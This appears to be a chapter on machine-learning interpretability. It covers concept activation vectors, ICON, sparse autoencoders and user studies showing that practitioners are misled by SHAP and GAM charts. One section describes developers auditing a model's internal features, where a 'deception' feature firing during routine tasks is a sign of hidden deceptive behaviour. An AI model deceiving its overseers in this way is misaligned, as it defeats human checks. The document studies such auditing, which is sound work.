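$$S_C(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C \qquad \text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the layer's activations for input $x$, $h_k$ is the part of the network that maps those activations to the score for class $k$, $v_C$ is the concept vector, and $X_k$ is the set of inputs in class $k$. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) explains that a score near 1 means the concept pushes the model towards the class, a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect, and a low score means it pushes the model away from the class.

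Even a random collection of photographs produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of a well-known image classifier, this test eliminated "dotted" as an explanation for zebras, despite its high score. The concepts that passed included stripes for zebras and red for fire engines, but also "female" for aprons, which is the reverse of the captioning model's mistake.

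The researchers checked TCAV on four networks whose behaviour they could establish independently. They trained the networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom, and varied how often the word was right. They then tested each network without the words. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been using the picture. TCAV agreed with this measure for cabs, where the networks mostly used the picture, and for cucumbers, where their use of the picture varied. The researchers also showed heatmaps of two of the networks to 50 people online, who judged correctly whether the picture or the word mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The heatmaps came from different methods than the one in SpRAy, so this doesn't show that SpRAy's are equally hard to read.

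TCAV measures how often a concept has a positive effect but does not account for its size. If the apron direction raises the score by 0.1 in nine photographs and lowers it by 5 in the tenth, the TCAV score is 0.9, although the average effect is −0.41. This is another form of the problem with averaged attributions. *$\alpha$-TCAV* (2026) describes the score as a measure of how common positive effects are.

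### How concept vectors have fared

*E-TCAV* (2026), which offers a faster approximation of TCAV, describes TCAV as still widely used but notes that different layers often give conflicting results about whether a concept is present. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Explaining Explainability*, using simple synthetic images of coloured shapes. For one class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. They scored the consistency between layers from 0 to 1, and 23% of the scores were 0.5 or lower, compared with 14% for a network trained on ordinary photographs.

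Nicolson and colleagues proved that vectors in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the part of the network between those layers is a linear function, possibly plus a function that repeats exactly once per step along the concept vector. Real networks are very unlikely to have this form. A concept vector therefore describes one layer's version of the concept, and they advise checking several layers.

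*GCAV* (2025) tries to solve the problem by combining the layers' vectors into a global one, and reports that the scores then vary much less between layers. More consistent scores are easier to report, but if the layers represent different aspects of a concept, the consistency may only hide those differences.

Overlap between concepts is a more serious problem. Nicolson and colleagues made a set of images in which every red shape was a triangle, and trained a network to recognise striped triangles. Red had no bearing on the correct answer, yet it received a high TCAV score. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the vectors for "red" and "triangle", because the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. This accuracy shows that the network doesn't need to see red, but it could still treat red as a small extra sign of a triangle, which would cause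 no mistakes if red shapes were always triangles. A high TCAV score therefore doesn't show whether a network uses red or only represents it close to "triangle".

In their skin-cancer example, linear classifiers trained to distinguish medical concepts such as irregular streaks from random images were right only 50% to 65% of the time. Replacing the random images with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. This suggests that a vector that barely separates its own examples shouldn't be named after the concept, whatever its TCAV score.

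Rane and colleagues think the whole approach starts from the wrong question. Concept vectors, and similar classifiers called linear probes, test whether a concept can be read from a layer's activations. A concept can pass this test without the model using it, if it happens to accompany something the model does use. The researchers trained a skin-cancer model on photographs with no microscope lens visible, then audited it on photographs in which a lens often appeared with melanoma. The model could not have learned to rely on the lens, but a linear probe assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance, and the score rose as lens and melanoma coincided more often. For a time stamp absent from another model's training data, one type of concept vector gave scores from 0.5% to 11%.

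Their alternative, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each named concept explains after accounting for the other named concepts and the correct answer. In both tests it attributed less than 1% to the unlearned object. When the researchers trained ten models with more and more microscope lenses in the melanoma photographs, the lens's share of the importance at the output rose from about zero to 43%. ICON also reports how much of the variation no concept on the list explains. A large remainder may mean that the list is missing something, or that the model represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method misses.

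These results are good, but the evidence so far comes mostly from the researchers' own tests. In simulated images, ICON still misplaced about a third of the importance at two layers before the output, compared with about half for the best alternative. It also assigns any variation that two concepts share to whichever contributes most. If a model uses both sex and income, and the two are correlated, some of income's importance may be attributed to sex.

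### What has it learned that nobody thought to ask about?

TCAV and ICON could have confirmed a suspicion about aprons, but only if someone already had it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidate concepts without anyone naming them first. Most recent work applies SAEs to language models, where a single unit usually responds to several unrelated things, so examining units one at a time reveals little.

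An SAE is a small additional network that researchers train on another model's activations. It converts a list of activations, $x$, into a list of features, $z$, which is often much longer, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the features. The rebuilt version is $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first part measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations. The second adds up the sizes of the features and multiplies the sum by a weight, $\lambda$, so that most features stay at zero. Suppose one description of a sentence has an error of 1.0 and features that add up to 3, and another has an error of 0.8 and features that add up to 10. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 1.3 and 1.8, so the first description has the lower total. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they are 1.03 and 0.9, so the second does. A popular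 variant drops the penalty on feature sizes and keeps only the $K$ largest features.

The idea is that a whole library covers a huge number of subjects, but a single sentence covers only a few. If the SAE has to describe each sentence with only a handful of features, each feature has a fair chance of standing for one recognisable thing.

The features have no names at first. To label one, researchers give a language model some texts in which the feature is strong and some in which it is weak, and ask what the first group has in common. They can check the label by having a language model mark other texts for it and comparing the marks with the feature's values. Early work produced labels such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". For images, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) matches features with words from a large vocabulary, using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in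 a shared space.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

SAEs attracted great enthusiasm in 2024. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its chatbot Claude and, by increasing it, made a version that brought up the bridge in almost every answer. Results in early 2025 were disappointing, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs lower priority.

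Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the disappointing results all come from tasks in which the researchers knew the concept before they started. In one evaluation, researchers trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the language model's activations directly. In another evaluation, of 500 concepts, prompting a model to include a concept worked better than turning up the corresponding feature.

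Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the features come from an imperfect copy of the activations and so contain less information, and because language models are very good at following instructions. But when nobody knows which concepts matter, neither a prompt nor an ordinary classifier can list them. SAEs have done well at finding such concepts. In one study of what makes news headlines attract readers, researchers selected the SAE features that best predicted engagement and had a language model label them. Compared with methods that didn't use an SAE, this produced more ideas that held up statistically, and people rated the ideas as more helpful.

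Another study examined how a language model writes a rhyming couplet whose lines end in "grab it" and "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" became active as soon as the model finished the first line, before it wrote any of the second. This suggested that the model was planning its rhyme. The researchers then altered the model's internal features to confirm this.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs are also improving at tasks where the concept is known, so their distinction reflects the current evidence more than a permanent limit. Their best argument is that a discovered concept is easy to check. If a feature's label suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, a researcher can mark by hand which headlines are about protests and test the claim without using the SAE again, so a faulty feature wastes some time but doesn't corrupt the conclusion.

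Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) weaken this reassurance in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial data in which they knew all the true features. Three of the four SAE designs they tried found only 7% to 9% of those features, even though the rebuilt data captured about 71% of the variation. On real activations, they compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs partly fixed at random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and did about as well at detecting concepts and editing the model's behaviour.

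Checking a discovered concept protects against false features but not against missing ones. If an SAE finds 9% of the features present, every feature it found may pass the check while the important shortcut is missing. SAEs may find a larger share of the features in real models than in artificial data, but nobody has a complete list of a real model's features to compare with.

The check is also weaker for claims about a model than for claims about the world. Marking headlines by hand can show that protests attract readers, but not that a language model relies on the idea of protest. Finding an active feature can't show this either, because models also represent things they don't use. The clean skin-cancer model, for instance, represented the microscope lens in its early layers and filtered it out later. In the rhyming study, the convincing evidence came from altering the features.

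An SAE would still have been a good place for the data scientist to start. She could have looked for features that were stronger in the 32 photographs that only Model A got wrong than in the ones it got right. An apron feature, if the SAE had one, would probably have been near the top of the list, and she could have gone straight to photographs of men in workshops.

### Internal features in developers' audits

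Companies that develop language models have the access to study their internal features, and some have begun to do so before releasing a model. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that Anthropic analysed internal activations during a safety audit of Claude in 2025. They list this analysis as an example of interpretability research with a precisely described and well-tested use.

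Features help in an audit because testers can try only a limited number of prompts. A feature that activates unexpectedly, such as one labelled "deception" during a routine task, shows them where to look next. But Orgad and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which research is useful only if it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. Studying activations during an audit meets this standard only if it changes what the auditors test, fix or release.

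Most research doesn't get that far. Orgad and colleagues write that successful cases are a relatively small part of the literature, and that reviewers at a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability still flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as not practical enough. Most methods also need a model's weights or activations, which companies usually keep private for their most powerful models, so an outsider such as a regulator would need the developer's help to check the developer's claim about a "deception" feature.

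Some audits avoid this problem by applying SAEs to the text that models produce. Peng and colleagues describe one that compared two versions of an open language model and found that the larger was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. In another, researchers looked for features that predicted which of two answers people had preferred in data used to train chatbots. People often preferred toxic answers and rejected ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer could use that finding to remove the toxic examples before training, without examining the model's internals.

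### Which methods suggest ideas, and which can test them

| Method | What the user has to name first | An idea it could suggest | A test of that idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM curve | A feature, or nothing if there are few curves | Asthma lowers predicted risk | None needed for the model itself |
| Partial dependence plot | A feature | An income of 30 gives mixed results | Vary income separately in each postcode |
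| Averaged attributions | Nothing | The postcode matters | Change the postcode and keep the income fixed |
| Clustered heatmaps | Nothing | The classifier uses a copyright tag | Remove the tag, or add it to a car |
| TCAV or ICON | A concept | Aprons push the model towards "woman" | Compare men with and without aprons in similar places |
| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing | The model plans its rhymes | Alter the feature and see whether the rhyme changes |

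Only the GAM curve directly shows what the model computes. Clustered heatmaps and SAEs are better sources of ideas when a practitioner has no hypothesis yet, as long as she treats their groups and labels as guesses.

TCAV and ICON are harder to classify. They resemble tests because the user names a concept in advance and receives a score that could contradict her expectation. A concept that fails TCAV's significance test loses some support. But the red triangles and the microscope lens show that a high score from a concept vector is weak evidence that the model uses the concept. ICON does better with objects the model never learned, although it also measures what is in the activations. Neither method shows what the model would do with an altered photograph.

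Changing the photograph is the most direct test. The altered Ferrari is convincing because only the tag changed. But one altered picture shows only that the tag can change an answer, and measuring how often it does takes many pictures, including some without cars. It also helps if the change could happen in use. A pasted apron with hard edges might change the model's answer for reasons unrelated to aprons, so photographs of men actually wearing them would be worth the extra trouble.

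## When a plausible explanation is wrong

A practitioner will look for photographs of men in aprons only if she doubts the explanation she already has. Often she has no reason to doubt it, because a false explanation can look entirely sensible. A chart may misrepresent what a model computes. It may also accurately show a pattern that the model learned from bad data, or the practitioner may misread it. In experiments, all three problems have misled practitioners.

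### A spike at 38

Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two popular explanation tools. They interviewed six data scientists about problems they had at work, then built those problems into a task for 11 people at a large technology company. Each person received census records from 1994, a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and a tool for explaining the model. Six had a GAM and its curves, and five had SHAP charts for a model made of decision trees. Both models were about 90% accurate.

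The researchers had tampered with some of the data. For instance, they set the age to 38, the average in the data, for 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000. Practitioners often fill in missing values with the average, so they could easily meet the same error at work.

In an invented example, 2,500 of 10,000 people are high earners, and 250 people are really 38, of whom 80 (32%) are high earners. The change sets the age of 250 high earners to 38, though about eight of them were 38 already. The data now contain 492 people aged 38, of whom 322 (65%) are high earners. A model trained on these records will predict high incomes at 38, and its age curve will correctly show a spike there.

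| Problem | What participants had to notice | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Predictions jump at age 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Old data | A model trained on 1994 records may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicates | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" are separate categories | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two features both record education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Someone cut working hours into four bins for no clear reason | 3 of 11 |
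| Too few cases | Twenty misclassified people are not enough to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, according to the paper (the counts in the table give 2.6). They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The marking was lenient, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests counted as finding a problem.

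Even 2.5 overstates how well participants spotted problems, because a person can know that 1994 was a long time ago, or that 20 cases are few, without looking at a chart. The other four problems required noticing something odd in the data or the charts, and participants did this 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the questions named the features concerned.

One GAM user saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user was more careful and ran a separate statistical test on age. The result matched the chart, so the user concluded that there was no problem and gave confidence ratings of 7. But the test used the same altered records as the model, so it could only repeat the error. Counting the people of each age would have been a better check.

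Some participants trusted the tools because other people did. One who hadn't fully grasped SHAP values assumed there was a reason the tool showed them. Two others, however, largely stopped relying on the tool when it didn't come with an explanation.

### Charts with the wrong names

Eleven people are too few to show how common this is, so the researchers also surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the real charts. For the others, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the overall ranking and in the explanations of single predictions, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

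| Outcome | Effect of rearranging the names | GAM compared with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at reading the charts | No difference | GAM users more accurate |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | No difference | GAM users more confident |
| Mental effort | No difference | GAM users reported less |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference | No difference |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower | GAM users less confident when the names were wrong |
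| Willingness to deploy the model | No difference | No difference |
| Suspicions mentioned in written answers | No difference | No difference |

People who saw the nonsensical charts lost some confidence in the model, but they were about as willing to deploy it as everyone else. Across all groups, 18.3% rated the model low for deployment, 14.2% were neutral, and the remaining two-thirds or so thought it was ready.

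Participants may have responded as they did because deployment was hypothetical and a bad decision had no consequences. With around 50 people in each group, the survey could also have missed a modest difference. The models' accuracy, still about 90%, is a less convincing explanation. A careful person could have decided that the chart was broken and the model was fine, but would then have lost confidence in the explanation and kept it in the model. The survey found the reverse, and few participants voiced suspicions about the tools.

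Many participants invented reasons for what they saw. One, looking at correct charts, approved of the model predicting a better chance of a high income for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit assets. People can easily invent a reason like this for almost any feature, whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

Kaur and colleagues asked participants what the charts' score axis represented. Only 5.6% described it accurately for charts of single predictions, and only 1.9% for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the charts at all, and often mistook the scores for the data's labels or the model's predictions.

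The results favour GAMs, but the study compared two software packages explaining two different models, so the advantage may come partly from clearer graphics. The advantage also has limits, since a GAM user accepted the spike at 38 despite seeing a curve that represented the model exactly.

Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer tended to give lower deployment ratings, as did people who read the charts more accurately. Exceptions included a participant with two months' experience who worried that the spike described a very specific group, and another with four years' experience who saw no red flags in the rearranged charts.

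### The feeling of understanding

Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts Rozenblit and Keil's original experiments, in which people felt they knew how things like zippers and bicycles worked, but their confidence collapsed when they had to explain them in detail.

Chromik, Eiband and Butz (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people without technical training, who had to work out how a whole model behaved from local explanations made of additive scores. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* reports that they also did poorly at predicting the model's decisions on new cases.

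Preliminary results in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) support the same conclusion. People who saw Shapley explanations overestimated how well they could generalise to other cases, and wrongly thought they knew which change would get them a different outcome. People who saw a transparent model generalised much better, and rated their ability to do so higher.

Ease of reading may even be a warning sign. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people on information that an explanation stated and on information that it left out. Participants found an explanation easiest to understand when they scored well on what was stated and badly on what was left out. Ana's letter from the lender was clear, but she still assumed that everybody needed an income of 40, which it didn't say.

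These studies are not mainly about practitioners, whose confidence has some value. In the 2020 survey, people who were more confident that they understood the charts also read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. But the questions asked for facts such as which feature ranked third, and someone can read a chart correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, as the data scientist who accepted the spike did.

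### Less time and fewer correct answers

None of these results shows that practitioners would have done better without an explanation. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested this directly with 119 practitioners and the same census data, including the false 38s. One group had a model and a programming notebook but no ready-made explanations. The other four groups each had GAM charts, SHAP charts, or one of two interactive tools from Microsoft and Google.

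Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. The paper illustrates the difficulty by considering which change would reverse a model's prediction that a 37-year-old Titanic passenger survives. Raising the passenger's age to 70 leaves the prediction unchanged because the passenger travelled first class, though it sounds like the right answer because older passengers were less likely to survive.

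| | No tool | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Microsoft's tool | Google's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (out of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |

People with a tool spent about a fifth as long and scored about 17 percentage points lower. The interactive tools, which Kaur and colleagues had expected to make people think harder, took more effort to use without improving people's answers. One participant complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". The researchers explain the results by bounded rationality, the theory that people with limited time and attention satisfice, meaning they stop looking once they find an answer that is good enough.

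If that is the whole explanation, most of the extra mistakes should be plausible. Readers can check this against the published counts, because the researchers wrote some wrong options to look right on the chart or to agree with common sense, and others to be simply wrong.

| Answer | No tool (125 answers) | Any tool (470 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74 (59%) | 199 (42%) |
| Wrong but plausible | 44 (35%) | 200 (43%) |
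| Wrong and not plausible | 7 (6%) | 71 (15%) |

Plausible mistakes rose by about 7 points and other mistakes by nearly 10, so the plausibility of wrong answers doesn't explain all the errors people made with the tools. Many participants seem to have been in a hurry or confused, and chose answers they had little reason to choose.

The group without a tool could also get explanations. Its notebook linked to software that produced them, and its hints included code for ranking the features and a picture explaining a single prediction. On average, these participants opened three of the five hints. The experiment therefore compares explanations that people had to work for with explanations already on the screen, and the work may be what helped. It only weakly supports the paper's broader claim that interpretability tools can impair understanding.

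Unlike in the 2020 survey, the less confident people were in their answers, the more accurate they tended to be (a correlation of −0.25). This may be partly because the group without a tool was both less confident and more accurate. The questions were also harder, since they asked what the data and the model would do as well as what a chart showed.

Participants in such experiments may know less than they claim. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) first recruited through public forums and LinkedIn, and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In interviews, most of these people turned out to know much less than their scores implied, and they were using generative AI during the study. Almost all had rated their own knowledge highly. The researchers discarded them and recruited through trusted networks instead. Both of Kaur's larger studies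 advertised on social media and screened people by their own ratings of their experience, so some of their practitioners may have been less expert than they claimed. The 2020 survey mostly predates participants' use of chatbots.

Naqvi and colleagues studied 23 data scientists (12 experts and 11 novices), who explored the Titanic data with SHAP for about an hour. Novices treated the SHAP charts as the truth and went back to them before answering. Experts used the charts to check ideas they already had, and often wrote their own code instead. Several experts blamed SHAP for faults that were really in the data or the model, and only two correctly told these sources of error apart. Novices got 81% of the final questions right and experts 74%, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

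This follow-up comes from the same research group and does not repeat the earlier experiment, so it is not an independent replication. But its participants spent about 20 minutes on the SHAP charts alone and answered most questions correctly. The scores can't be compared directly because the two studies asked different questions. Still, the result makes it seem unlikely that the charts themselves prevent people from understanding a model.

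### One X-ray and two stories

Someone could have caught the earlier wrong answers by looking more closely, but a closer look at the explanation might not have been enough with the models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The saliency maps in Kaur and colleagues' radiologist scenario, which come from a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, highlight parts of the lungs as well as the left and right markers.

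A radiologist can explain such a map in two ways that both fit it. The model may rely on the lungs, in which case the bright spots at the edge are noise or the result of a patient moving. Or it may detect where an X-ray came from, in which case the lungs matter much less than they seem to.

The second story could happen in practice. Suppose all the positive X-rays in the training data come from a hospital that prints its markers in one style, and all the negative ones come from a hospital with a different style. A model that uses only the marker will be right every time on this data. At a third hospital, where every X-ray has the same marker, it will give every patient the same result.

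The stories make different predictions about untested images. If the model examines the lungs, pasting the marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one should change the model's output little. DeGrave and colleagues reported that systems of this kind looked accurate but failed in new hospitals, which supports the second story. Such failures can have other causes, such as different equipment, so changing the marker is a more specific test.

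In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models to rely on shortcuts they had planted, then tested whether explanations would reveal the shortcuts to someone who didn't know what to look for. They tried feature attributions, concept vectors and rankings of the most influential training examples. None was effective, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background, which has no outline to highlight. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a shortcut in models that did not use it.

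The blue padding in the aeroplane photographs is a partial exception, but SpRAy revealed it only by grouping many heatmaps. Shortcuts are hardest to discover when someone views heatmaps one at a time, as a radiologist would.

### Explanations that disagree

Explanation methods often disagree even when none is wrong, so when several explanations are compared, one that differs from the rest is not necessarily false. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that practitioners often use rules of thumb to choose between them.

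The invented pneumonia model with two inputs, asthma and fever, shows how this happens. For a patient with both, the model predicted a 10% risk of death, and SHAP assigned −8 points to asthma and +4 to fever. A simpler method switches off one input at a time and records the change in risk. Without the fever the risk would be 6%, so fever again gets +4. Without the asthma it would be 30%, so asthma gets −20. Both calculations are correct. Their results for asthma differ by a factor of 2.5 because SHAP averages over patients whose fever is unknown, while the simpler method considers only this patient.

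A practitioner who picks whichever number seems more reasonable is using the wrong criterion. If she wants to know what the model would predict for this patient without asthma, the answer is 20 points higher. SHAP's −8 does not measure that change.

Models trained on the same data can also produce different explanations. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula with four inputs and trained five kinds of model. All had low error, but their average SHAP values differed. For recent credit inquiries, for example, the models' values ranged from 35.6 to 41.8, while the formula's true value was 37.5.

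Li takes this as evidence that no single explanation can be relied on, but the models' rankings differed only slightly. All five models ranked inquiries first and credit history second, as the formula does. Two of them swapped the remaining inputs, whose true values were almost equal at 24 and 25. Each set of values may be accurate for its own model, in which case the explanations do not contradict one another. The example does show that an accurate explanation of one good model may be slightly wrong about the world, and that a different good model may have learned something else.

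*How can we trust opaque systems* (2025) argues that several methods can give consistent results and all be wrong. The data scientist's statistical test agreed with SHAP about age, but both were wrong because they relied on the same false ages.

### The pessimistic argument

Together these findings support a gloomy view of explaining models to people:

1. People who see an explanation stop at the first account that seems plausible.
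2. A false account can seem as plausible as a true one.
3. Once people accept an account, they interpret later evidence to fit it.
4. Without the explanation, they would have been less likely to hold a false belief, or would have held it less firmly.
5. So explanations entrench errors about models.

The first premise is too strong. Practitioners in the 2024 experiment did stop early, as we would expect from Weick's claim that people prefer plausibility to accuracy. But a third of the people surveyed in 2020 did not call the model ready, and the experts in the Titanic study kept running their own checks. How soon people stop also depends on the stakes. Naqvi and colleagues cite recent work showing that over-reliance on AI varied with the difficulty of the task, the clarity of the explanation and the incentives. A participant working for a $25 gift card has less reason to keep checking than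 someone who will be held responsible for the model.

The second premise has the best support. The survey participants found rearranged charts as reasonable as real ones, and the X-ray maps fit a true explanation and a false one equally well. But the participants who saw rearranged charts lost confidence in the model, so they could partly tell the difference.

The third is believable, but most of the evidence for it comes from other subjects. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reviews research on learning in which people protect mistaken beliefs with "knowledge shields", arguments that let them keep an oversimplified idea. The experts in the Titanic study did something similar when they stopped consulting the charts and relied on their first impressions. But participants in these studies spent only about an hour with a model. Showing that an error is entrenched would require giving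 people contrary evidence later, perhaps after a week, and seeing who changed their mind.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which only the 2024 experiment tests directly. Its result fits the premise, but the group that did better could also look at explanations if it made the effort. The pneumonia project offers some support for the other side, because the doctors could read the rule and object to it.

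Showing practitioners an explanation does not reliably improve their knowledge of a model, and it can make things worse by persuading them that they have already looked hard enough. This is a reason to change how people use explanations, but only a weak reason to withhold them.

### Is a useful explanation good enough?

Li responds differently to the shortage of true explanations and looks for useful ones instead. Li quotes Weick's idea that an account is valuable partly because it guides action, and proposes collecting a set of explanations that fit the data about equally well and help a model predict. This is called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

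Three language-model agents build the set. One writes explanations, another uses them to make predictions, and the last revises the instructions when the two don't match. They repeat this until the error stops falling. Li reports more accurate predictions than existing methods on customers leaving a company, patients' survival, and clicks on a live-streaming platform. (The explanations are written by language models, and Sarkar (2024) argues that such text does not describe the process behind a model's own output.)

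Testing whether an explanation is useful, meaning that it improves predictions, would have caught few of the errors described here, although anyone can run the test and it rules out stories that sound good but don't improve predictions. "Asthmatics are less likely to die of pneumonia" improves predictions across all the records the Pittsburgh team had. A rule about marker styles would improve predictions on X-rays from the two original hospitals. Collecting many such explanations does not help if they all rely on the same marker.

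Li's own first theorem makes the danger precise. Suppose an explanation's predictions are about as accurate as the truth on the training data, with a difference in error of at most $\varepsilon_0$, but there is a group of cases on which its error is worse by at least $\delta$. If a share $\lambda$ of the new data comes from that group and the rest resembles the training data, the explanation's extra error is at least

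$$\lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$$

For the X-ray model, the troublesome group consists of images whose marker and diagnosis don't match. With $\delta = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$, these images add at least 7 percentage points of error if they make up 10% of the total, and at least 39 if they make up 50%. An explanation can therefore be useful for years, then fail when a hospital changes its markers. Li tests the method on shifted data and on later time periods, which is the right kind of test, but it can only reveal the shifts that somebody thought to include.

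Li defines faithfulness as closeness to the true relationship in the data, which is the wrong standard for auditing an existing model. If the model relies on markers, an accurate account of how COVID-19 affects the lungs would be useful to a doctor but would misdescribe the model.

Usefulness is a reasonable standard for people who can test an explanation on the kind of cases they will apply it to. The insurer forecasting deaths under usual care can do this, but the hospital that wanted to send low-risk patients home could not, because its records contained nobody who had been sent home.

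### Guessing first

The simplest remedy is to make people commit to a guess before they see the explanation, as Kaur and colleagues' claim about retrospection in *Sensible AI* implies. The practitioners who had to search for explanations scored higher, which supports this remedy indirectly, but they also spent five times as long on the task. An experiment would need to give everyone the same amount of time and vary only whether they guess first.

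Guessing a curve's shape before seeing it would probably help with the spike at 38, because most people would sketch a smooth rise in income through middle age and then see that the actual curve is different. It would not help with the heart-rate curve in the pneumonia data. Someone who guesses that very slow and very fast heart rates are dangerous will find that the curve matches, even though it has no patients in the middle. Guessing first helps people notice explanations that look odd, but it can also strengthen their belief in false ones that look normal.

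### Weighing rival hypotheses

In 2023 Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which a system helps people consider several hypotheses and shows the evidence for and against each instead of recommending one. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that applies this principle to skin cancer diagnosis. The term "data-frame" comes from Klein's account of fitting data and frames to each other.

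The prototype's model first estimates whether a photograph shows certain medical features, such as streaks, and then predicts a diagnosis from those features. The prototype suggests possible diagnoses and shows the doctor which features support each one and which count against it. The doctor can correct a feature, mark a suspicious area or add a diagnosis, and the system updates the rest. The researchers had not yet tested the prototype with dermatologists.

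The same approach suits the spike at 38, although the prototype is for diagnosing patients and not for examining models.

| Evidence | "Incomes really peak at 38" | "Somebody filled in missing ages" |
|---|---|---|
| The curve jumps at 38 | Fits | Fits |
| People recorded as 37 or 39 earn ordinary amounts | Hard to explain | Fits |
| Far more people are 38 than 37 or 39 | Hard to explain | Fits |
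| The average age in the data is 38 | A coincidence | Fits |

The chart provides only the first row, which does not distinguish between the hypotheses. Writing down the second hypothesis gives someone a reason to collect the other rows.

Zheng and colleagues describe the process mathematically, and their stopping rule shows where it can go wrong. Each hypothesis on the list receives a score between 0 and 1 for how well it explains the evidence gathered so far. With $n$ hypotheses, the process ends as soon as

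$$\max(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n) \geq \tau$$

where $s_i$ is the score of hypothesis $i$ and $\tau$ is the threshold for acceptance. The hypothesis with the highest score wins. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the only hypothesis on the list is that incomes peak at 38. On the evidence of the curve alone it might score 0.8, and the search would end. This is satisficing written as a formula. A higher threshold would keep the search going for longer, but the more important protection is to require at least one serious rival before anyone can stop.

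Someone has to think of the rival explanation. The prototype can suggest diagnoses because dermatologists already have a list of them. No one has a list of everything that can go wrong with a model, and most people who tried to write one would leave out Adebayo and colleagues' blurred backgrounds.

### Changing what people see, and when

*Sensible AI* claims that order matters, but that claim leaves open which order is best. One novice in the Titanic study saw a chart suggesting that sex affected survival, then accepted the explanation of a single prediction because it seemed to match. Both charts came from the same model, so the second could hardly count as independent confirmation of the first. Showing people the raw data before any chart of the model would make this circular checking less tempting. A bar chart of ages with one very tall bar at 38 might have led people to ask why that bar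 was so tall before they came up with a story about middle-aged earners.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) suggests pairing explanations. Its method first lists what an explanation states and what it leaves unspecified, so that a second explanation can address what people would otherwise assume. For Ana's letter, the second explanation would give the income threshold in another postcode. Pairing is a good idea when the designer can predict the misunderstanding, but it gives people more to read, and the interactive tools in the 2024 experiment suggest that this can be a problem.

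Another possibility is to make answers easier to check, which is how well-designed explanations reduced over-reliance in the research that Naqvi and colleagues cite. Microsoft's and Google's tools already offered many ways to check, and participants found them stressful, so a designer would have to choose the one check most likely to matter and put it next to the chart. For an age curve, that might be the number of people recorded at each single year of age, although the practitioner would still have to wonder why so many of them were 38.

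## How to test whether someone understands a model

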